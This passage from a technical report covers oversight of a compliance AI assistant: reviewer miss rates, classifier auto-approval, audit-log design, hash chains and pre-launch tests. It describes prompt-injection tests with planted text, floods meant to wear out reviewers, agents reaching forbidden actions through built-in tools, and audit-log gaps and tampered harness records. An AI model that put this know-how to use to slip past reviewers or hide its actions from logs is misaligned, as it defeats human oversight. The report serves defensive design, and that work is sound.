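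|---|---|---|
| Person only | 1.73 | 90 |
| Automated check only | 0.22 | 11.5 |
| Both, with independent misses | 0.19 | 9.9 |
| Both, at the rate in Anthropic's counts | 0.21 | 10.9 |

At these rates, if the company paid a person to review everything after the check, the 200 reviews a week would prevent less than one bad approval a year.

The independence assumption would matter much more if reviewers were better. If they caught 76% of bad proposals, as the volunteers with the best display did, multiplying the miss rates would give about 3 bad approvals a year. But if the reviewers missed the same proposals that the check missed, the true number could be close to 11.5. Reviewers might also be less careful if they knew that every proposal they saw had already passed a check.

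The 89% may not hold for security records either. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, a model that screened security alerts closed about 90% of the false alarms, but also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts that showed part of an attack. A check that missed bad proposals at that rate would let about one a week through to the reviewers.

### Asking for fewer decisions

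Anthropic's figures for plans suggest that an organisation should ask its reviewers for fewer, larger decisions, but Yan's results show that reducing the number isn't enough. One group in that study set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private data. The group saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions, against 60% for people who decided on every action. When prompted about an unrequested action, the group approved it 67% of the time. Writing the rules may have reassured them, although Yan did not test that explanation.

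A larger decision can also hide a harmful detail. Hossain and colleagues included some violations that depended on several earlier steps, and volunteers approved 7 of 30 with a plain event log and 7 of 30 with the improved display. Pellworth therefore groups changes only when they concern the same control and come from the same investigation. Its proposal for the access review already does this, since the changes to all three fields depend on whether the review failed.

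The evidence is stronger for refusing whole categories of action, because that doesn't depend on anyone's attention. In Yan's study, the "never" rules stopped all 31 of the unrequested actions they covered. But participants chose "never" for only 16 of 140 rules, probably because a total ban on spending or sending messages would have blocked work they wanted done. Some categories of change to a control register are easier to ban. Pellworth already refuses deletions of history and changes to the assistant's own permissions, so no reviewer can approve one by accident.

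The software has to recognise the category correctly. Yan also built a model-based tool that sorted other tools by their consequences, but it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have covered. Pellworth sorts proposals by the field they change, which ordinary code can identify exactly.

Each reviewer still needs a limit on how many of the remaining proposals they handle. At four minutes each, reviewing 200 proposals a week would take more than 13 hours. If each reviewer handles at most 15 a day, which is an hour's work, the company needs three reviewers. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that human attention is limited, so a system that sends people five hundred actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five. Its results come from modelling, and no study here tests a limit of 15 or any other number. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test supports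 having a limit but doesn't show what it should be.

An attacker could also exploit a limit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers out. Someone who could make the assistant submit hundreds of trivial proposals might bury a report of a failed control. Pellworth puts proposals that report a failure at the front of the queue and stops the assistant from submitting more when the queue is full. Proposals over the limit wait until the next day, and no proposal is approved just because a reviewer ran out of time.

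### Evidence, second reviewers and test proposals

The experiment by Hossain and colleagues tested directly whether evidence helps. Twenty volunteers used each of four displays:

| What the display showed | Malicious proposals approved | Legitimate proposals approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
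| Those details, the user's original restriction and a full event log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the consequence linked to the events behind it | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts at all. The last drop, from 32.5% to 24.2%, could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from about 20 points better to 4 points worse. Reviewers also took about twice as long as with the short description and rejected slightly more good proposals.

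Evidence has to show what a change will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. A proposal that replaces one test with another can look just as routine, so Pellworth's approval page adds a line that software generates by comparing the two tests: "The payroll database will no longer be tested." The page also shows the policy's deadline and any current exceptions beside the proposed result, because the reviewers in Beck and colleagues' study did worst on errors that they could catch only by knowing the rules. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends showing whether an action can be undone, which takes only one more line.

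Professional analysts seem to want this kind of help. In a trial described in the *AI cybersecurity study* from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, analysts asked a model for a direct answer, such as whether something was malicious, in only 4% of their requests. CSIRO says they preferred to get evidence and context for making their own decisions.

Rejecting a proposal should take no more effort than approving one. When Beck and colleagues required participants to correct each figure they marked as wrong, participants marked fewer figures as wrong and let more errors through. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because they also rejected fewer correct figures, but in a control register a false approval usually does more harm than an unnecessary rejection. At Pellworth, the approver can reject with one click and give the reason later. A bonus for the most accurate participants had no clear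 effect, so paying approvers for accuracy is unlikely to solve the problem.

A second reviewer helps less than it seems if both reviewers click through. Two people who each miss 86.4% of bad proposals would together miss about 75%, even with independent misses:

0.864 × 0.864 ≈ 0.75

Two who each miss 24.2% would together miss about 6%. It is therefore better to improve the first review before paying for another.

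Beck and colleagues warn that two reviewers who start from the same draft may also miss the same mistakes, so their agreement can overstate the quality of their work. Pellworth requires two reviewers for exceptions and changes of approver, and the second sees the evidence and answers the question before seeing the assistant's proposed value. The medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* also made their own estimate first, which may partly explain why they so rarely abandoned a correct estimate.

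Pellworth can't tell from any of these measures how well its own approvers are doing. It also can't tell from a high approval rate, for the reason given earlier, or from the time they spend on reviews. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same. That might reveal a reviewer who has stopped reading, but participants in Beck and colleagues' study spent an average of 55 seconds on a figure whether or not they judged it correctly.

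*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends planting known errors, as Anthropic did with its testers. Pellworth can occasionally add a false proposal to the queue, such as one that calls a review effective while a removal request is still open. Some of the errors should break a rule, since a reviewer who catches every wrong date may still miss a broken rule. The apply service has to refuse a test proposal even if someone approves it.

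With about 20 real proposals a month, Pellworth can't plant many test proposals. If it adds 20 over a year and the approvers catch 16, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. That range is still narrow enough to distinguish their catch rate from that of Anthropic's testers. Approvers should be told that test proposals exist, because it's fair to them and may keep them reading, though none of these studies measured that effect.

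### Whether a classifier should approve control records

Anthropic defends automated approval by arguing that a classifier should be judged against what reviewers actually do, not what a careful reviewer would do. The classifier doesn't get tired, and in Anthropic's test it blocked more than six times as many dangerous commands as reviewers did. At Anthropic, it stopped Claude from assigning a role with full administrative control when the user had asked for read-only access to billing. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on three of its subscription plans.

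Willison points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. Compliance records contain many approvals that almost cover a proposed action, such as an exception for the previous quarter or a ticket about a different system.

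A classifier for control records would also need a different design. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the results of tool calls, which protects it from text planted in those results. It can therefore assess whether a user asked for an action, but not whether the sign-in log supports the result "ineffective". A check that read the log could assess that, but text in the log could mislead it.

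The security practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) largely insisted on keeping a person involved in decisions, and they ranked overreliance on a model as a greater concern than fabricated output. Their opinion about who should decide doesn't show that people catch more mistakes.

Accountability, the reason already given for having a person approve exceptions, is a better argument. An auditor needs someone to ask why the company accepted a risk. Anthropic's figures weaken even this argument, because someone who signed a proposal without reading it can't answer that question. A company could also name a manager to answer for the classifier's decisions, as it does for an automated test. That would be reasonable for correcting a department name, which has a right answer to check against. It works less well for an exception, because how much risk the company should accept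 isn't a fact a classifier can look up.

Anthropic's own advice is consistent with this distinction. In March, Anthropic called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and in August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Pellworth could let a classifier approve corrections to department names. If a proposal changes a status, test, exception or owner, the classifier may send it back or mark it for closer reading, but only a person may approve it.

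## Recording what the assistant did and testing the limits

Suppose the compliance manager approves proposal P-0318 on 1 October, and an auditor asks the following March how the access review came to be rated "ineffective". Pellworth needs a record of who asked the assistant, what it read and who approved the change. It also needs test results showing that the assistant couldn't have changed the register by another route.

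### What an audit entry must hold

NIST's control AU-3 sets out what an audit record should contain. Tarleton State University's *AU-3* lists six things: the type of event, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome, and who or what was involved. That is enough for a sign-in, but an assistant needs more detailed entries because one question can lead to dozens of tool calls, and the same question may lead to different calls the next time.

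*AI-Auth* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, sets the minimum fields for logging what AI agents do. They include the agent, the person it acts for, the tool, and the decision to allow or refuse. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that the fields include the requested action but not its arguments, such as the recipient of an email. Without the arguments, an entry for "search logs" could mean a search of one account or of the whole company.

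Pellworth's gateway and apply service write these two entries for the access review:

| Field | Search for sign-ins | Approved change |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 October, 10:36 | 1 October, 14:05 |
| User | The analyst, by employee number | The analyst, by employee number |
| Assistant and model | Configuration 7, with the model's exact version | Configuration 7, with the model's exact version |
| Tool | Saved sign-in search | Apply service, which the assistant can't call |
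| Arguments | Contractor's account, from 14 August | P-0318 and its hash |
| Records returned | One sign-in entry, by its ID, and a hash of the result | Control record, now version 13 |
| Decision | Allowed for the failing-test task | Allowed after all checks passed |
| Approver | None needed | Compliance manager, by employee number |

Both entries also carry the same session number, so an auditor can follow the case from the question to the change.

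The returned records help Pellworth find the cause of a wrong answer. If the assistant received the sign-in of 3 September and still answered "not used", the model made the mistake. If it never received the entry, the fault is in the search or the read scope. If a vendor's update makes the model misread dates, Pellworth can use the recorded model version to find every answer the new version gave.

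Pellworth stores the IDs of returned records instead of their contents, since copying the contents would create a second store of personal data. But the SIEM deletes its logs after 365 days, and the IDs can't be used to retrieve them after that. Pellworth therefore saves a copy of any log entry that supports an official result as evidence. An auditor can use the hash to confirm that the saved copy matches what the assistant received.

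Even a complete audit trail doesn't show that an answer was justified. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from material that only influenced it. Someone has to compare the answer with the records it cites to see whether they support it.

The source of an approval entry matters too. In a teaching example, Zhao describes a firm that claims a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window, but the server that issues permissions has no record of an approval. If the server's log is complete, that email disproves the firm's claim. Pellworth accepts approvals only from its approval page, which ties each one to the proposal's hash. Even that entry can't show whether the manager understood the proposal.

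### Whose name is on the entry

Grafana, whose software displays logs and performance measurements, offers an assistant that can create and update resources such as dashboards. According to Grafana's *Your data and security*, the assistant acts under the user's identity, and the audit log records its changes the same way as manual ones. Grafana Cloud has no separate audit log for the assistant, and its audit logs leave out full chat transcripts.

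This makes it hard to tell who did what. Suppose a compliance platform worked the same way and its log showed that an analyst had changed a control's owner. The analyst might have typed the change or asked the assistant to make it. The assistant might also have made it after reading planted text, while the analyst was asking about something else. An analyst couldn't prove that planted text had caused the change, and could also blame the assistant for a change they had made deliberately.

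Giving the assistant its own account creates the opposite problem, because the platform's log records the assistant but not the person who asked. Pellworth's gateway receives both identities and records them in its own log. An investigator can match those entries with the platform's by time, account and record.

The assistant should have an account that nobody else uses. In another part of Zhao's example, a mail gateway records four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's log contains only three. A person could have used the same account, so the records don't establish who sent the fourth.

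### Gaps in a product's own log

A vendor's audit log can also miss events. In August 2025, the security company Pistachio reported such a gap in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's files. When Copilot summarises a file, the audit log normally shows that it accessed the file for that user. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that when the user asked Copilot not to link to the file, Copilot still gave the summary, but the log did not record the access.

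An employee about to join a competitor could have used this flaw to read files without leaving a record. Users could also trigger it by accident, and Pistachio's researcher noticed it while testing a different feature. Pistachio says Microsoft rated the flaw "important", scheduled a full fix for 17 August and had no plans to tell customers.

OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) relies on press coverage, so it isn't independent confirmation, and it describes no specific case of harm. The account of Microsoft's replies comes from Pistachio, which sells security products. Pistachio's report is still fairly credible because it gives a simple way to reproduce the flaw and says that another researcher had disclosed it to Microsoft a year earlier. It doesn't establish how many companies have gaps in their logs.

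A similar problem is better documented in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes four kinds of administrative change that left no log entry, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. One removed an agent's sign-in requirement, and another turned off the logging of its conversations. Microsoft reproduced the problem and fixed it by October 2025. In November, two of the four again failed to appear reliably in the logs. Microsoft said in March 2026 that it couldn't reproduce this.

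Datadog sells tools for detecting such changes, but its test is easy to copy. The researchers made each change that should leave a log entry, waited 24 hours for late entries, and compared the log with their list of changes. Pellworth can run the same test on every tool its assistant may call.

### Keeping the assistant away from its own trail

An assistant that can edit its audit trail can remove the evidence of its mistakes. It could do so without meaning to hide anything, for example by following a planted instruction to delete an entry or a user's request to clear out old files.

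Under control AU-9, NIST requires organisations to protect audit records and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert someone when they detect any of these. NIST also warns that people with privileged access who are being audited could interfere with the records. Optional additions to AU-9 include storing records on a separate system, using write-once media, giving some privileged users read-only access, and requiring two people to approve a deletion.

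At Pellworth, the assistant has no tool that can write to the trail or change what goes into it. It also can't read the trail, because the arguments of past calls may contain an outsider's text, which could mislead the assistant as text in OpenClaw's own logs might have done. The engineers who maintain the gateway can read the trail, but deleting anything takes two people from outside that team.

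Logging can also fail because of a fault or a full disk. NIST's AU-5 requires an alert when this happens, with system shutdown as an optional addition. Shutting down a payroll system would be drastic, but an assistant's work can be delayed. Pellworth's gateway refuses every call while it can't write a log entry.

### A hash chain with three entries

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. Each entry includes the hash of the one before it, and the software calculates the new hash from both:

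hash of entry n = SHA-256(contents of entry n, joined to the hash of entry n − 1)

The first entry has nothing before it, so it uses a fixed value. The sample program in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the word "GENESIS". In this example, the hashes are invented and only four characters long:

| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
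| 1 | Assistant searched the contractor's sign-ins and received one row | GENESIS | 7c2e |
| 2 | Gateway refused the assistant's attempt to set the control to "OK" | 7c2e | b819 |
| 3 | Compliance manager approved P-0318 | b819 | 40da |

If someone changes "refused" to "allowed" in entry 2, its contents produce a different hash, such as e05f, which doesn't match the b819 stored in entries 2 and 3. Deleting entry 2 also breaks the chain, because entry 3 still refers to b819 but now follows an entry whose hash is 7c2e. A checking program recalculates the hashes from the start and reports the first mismatch.

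The chain doesn't show whether entries have been cut from the end. If someone deletes entry 3, which records the manager's approval, the first two entries still form a valid chain. Someone who can rewrite the whole log can change entry 2 and recalculate every later hash, because the formula is public.

A copy outside that person's control exposes both kinds of tampering. Every hour, Pellworth sends the number of entries and the latest hash to write-once storage run by a different administrator. If the copy shows three entries with 40da as the latest hash, but the log has two with b819 as the latest, someone has removed an entry. Entries written since the last copy remain unprotected, so an intruder could still erase up to an hour of activity.

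*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) acknowledges that its gateway's log needs an outside copy of the latest hash for the same reason. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes recording hashes on a blockchain, because a company that runs its own log still has to be trusted. Pellworth could get much of that benefit by emailing the latest hash to its auditor each week.

The hash shows that entries are missing but can't restore them, so Pellworth also adds the full trail to its nightly write-once copy. Long-lived copies make it harder to delete personal data. Kodathala's gateway encrypts the sensitive contents and can erase them without deleting the entry, which keeps the chain unbroken.

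### A second record for missing entries

Neither a hash chain nor an outside copy of it can reveal that an entry was never written. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with coding agents by altering a harness, the software that runs an agent and records what it does. In 14 runs, the altered harness left the model's reply out of the record, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

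Gaps in the record also appeared without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, sometimes rejected a model's reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This left tool calls out of the record in 19 of 28 runs in one part of the study.

Careful reading is a poor way to detect altered records. When Dai and colleagues made one alteration in each of 115 records, panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. Software did much better by comparing the records with a second log, which captured the traffic between harness and model from outside the harness. In a test with rules fixed in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The researchers' own script made the alterations and all the tasks were in coding, so the rates might differ for a compliance assistant.

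Pellworth already has a second record of most calls, in the compliance platform's change history and the SIEM's query log. Each night, a program compares these records with the gateway's trail. If the platform shows a change by the assistant's account or the write service with no matching gateway entry, the change reached the platform by another route. An allowed write that appears in the gateway's trail but not in the platform's history means that the call failed or the gateway entry is false.

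Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Few teams will therefore get such a record from an agent product without extra work.

### Four tests before launch

Pellworth runs four tests before any analyst uses the assistant, starting with the forbidden writes because a failure there could do the most damage.

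To test the limits, an engineer uses the assistant's real credential to call the compliance platform from a short script, bypassing the chat and the model. If the test went through the chat, a cautious model might not attempt a write, and the test wouldn't show whether the server would have rejected it. The script attempts every kind of write the platform offers, including those missing from the assistant's tool list. It runs on the live platform, since a test copy may have different permissions, but it targets a dummy control.

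The script also reads one permitted record. If that read also fails, the refusals may only be due to an expired credential. The engineer then tests the write service in the same way, for example by trying to add a file with the same name as an existing one.

The engineer repeats the attempts from the machine where the assistant runs. Kodathala tested two agent products with their built-in command, file and web tools still switched on. The model used those tools to perform the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway.

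Next, Pellworth requests records just outside each limit on the read scope:

- a sign-in from 13 August, one day too early;
- the 51st row of a search;
- the user agent of a permitted sign-in;
- the sign-ins of an employee nobody has flagged.

Requests just outside the scope check the limits themselves, while a request far outside it might fail for an unrelated reason. Pellworth also puts an invented phrase in a dummy exception record that the assistant shouldn't be able to read. The testers search everything the tools return for that phrase, because the model could receive it and leave it out of the answer.

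In the third test, the testers plant harmless text in test logs. Some of it is an instruction to add the word "marigold" to the answer, and some is a false claim, such as that the security team approved a suspicious sign-in. The test includes false claims because false claims of authority were much more effective than direct orders in the experiments described earlier. Pellworth's narrow searches keep most log text away from the model, so the testers also plant text in a reviewer's comment on a dummy access review. They warn the security team beforehand, and run each case again without the planted text to see whether the answer changes.

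Finally, an analyst submits a proposal and tries to approve it, and the head of security tries the same using two accounts. The engineer tries to approve a proposal with the assistant's credential. The testers also change a value after a valid approval and submit the same approval twice. All these attempts must fail to change the dummy control, while an ordinary approval by a second person must work.

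The audit trail must include every attempt by the assistant to read or change records, including refused attempts. If a refusal isn't logged, the register is still protected, but nobody can find out about the attack later.

### What a clean result shows

A server refuses a write by following a rule, so if an account has no permission to edit tests, every attempt fails for the same reason. Trying each forbidden action once is therefore usually enough until someone changes the permissions or the software. Although one successful write would disprove the claim that the assistant can't change the register, refusals can't prove that claim, because the testers may have missed an action or a route.

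A model may respond differently to the same text each time, so the planted-text test needs repeated trials. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is:

(1 − p)^n

With a failure rate of 1%, 300 trials would all succeed only about 4.9% of the time:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

If 300 trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 1% at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this upper limit, though the result is too high for small samples.

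| Trials with no failures | Failure rate is below, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Small test sets are common. Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios, and the models refused between 38% and 100% of them. Even eight refusals in eight independent trials are compatible with a failure rate of 31%. With the gateway in place, no attack succeeded against any model. This result is stronger evidence than the refusal rates because the gateway enforces a rule, although Kodathala designed the gateway being tested.

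The 1% figure is meaningful only if the trials resemble real use. If Pellworth runs 30 planted texts ten times each, it has 300 results but only 30 different attacks. If the model nearly always responds to a given text the same way, the evidence is closer to 30 trials, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5%. Fixed texts also don't test the model against an attacker who keeps revising the wording, as Tenet's researchers did.

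Even a true rate of 1% may be too high. If planted text reaches the assistant 50 times in a year, the chance of at least one failure is about 39%:

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39

That would be alarming if a failure changed a control record, but it is more tolerable if the server blocks every such change and the worst result is a wrong answer that someone checks against the log.

If one of the 300 trials fails, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. Pellworth should then find the cause, fix it and run a complete new set of trials with some new wording, because repeating the failed case alone would show only that the fix works for one sentence.

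### After launch

A clean result can become outdated when a vendor changes the product. Pellworth saves the full list of tools, with their descriptions and arguments, and compares it with the current list after each update. It also runs the comparison every night because vendors can change a hosted service at any time. The saved list includes arguments because "add evidence" could gain an option to replace files without changing its name. The gateway blocks any new or altered tool until someone has reviewed it.

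The software behind the tools can change while the list stays the same, as may have happened when Copilot Studio's log entries went missing again. Pellworth therefore repeats the server tests monthly and the planted-text trials whenever it changes the model or the model's instructions.

Between tests, someone reviews the refused calls. One refused attempt to edit a test may be an ordinary mistake by the model, but ten in a session, or one just after the assistant has read a stranger's text, need an investigation. A week with no refusals could mean that everything is working or that the log has stopped recording them, so Pellworth's script makes one forbidden call each night and raises an alarm if no refusal appears in the log.

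Pellworth also rehearses cutting off the assistant's access, because disabling an account doesn't always end the sessions it has already opened. The IETF draft requires systems to stop using stored tokens once they learn the tokens have been revoked. If a service ignores this and its tokens last an hour, the assistant could keep working for most of that hour. Sentinel's connector allows 100 calls a minute, so the assistant could make up to 6,000 calls in that time.

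During the rehearsal, a script makes a harmless permitted call every ten seconds while an administrator blocks the assistant at the gateway, disables its account and cancels its tokens. The time of the last successful call shows how long the shutdown took. The script also calls the platform directly, because a token could still work there after the gateway blocks the assistant. Pellworth then disables the write service's credential and freezes the approval queue so that no one can approve a harmful proposal the assistant submitted before the shutdown.

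Restoring the register takes more care. Suppose Pellworth discovers on 6 October that a fault in "add evidence" has let the assistant overwrite files since 2 October. Pellworth uses the trail to list every call to "add evidence" since the fault appeared, compares those files with the nightly copies, and restores only the ones that the assistant replaced. Restoring the whole register from the copy made on the night of 1 October would also erase four days of correct work by staff.

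A nightly copy won't contain a file that someone uploaded in the morning and the assistant overwrote that afternoon, so the person who uploaded it may have to supply it again. Pellworth practises the whole procedure once a year on a test copy, where one engineer overwrites a few files and another has to find and restore them using only the trail and the written instructions.

After a real restoration, Pellworth reruns the tests for every affected control. It also checks which customers saw a wrong status and whether the auditor received an export, because correcting the register doesn't correct copies other people already have.
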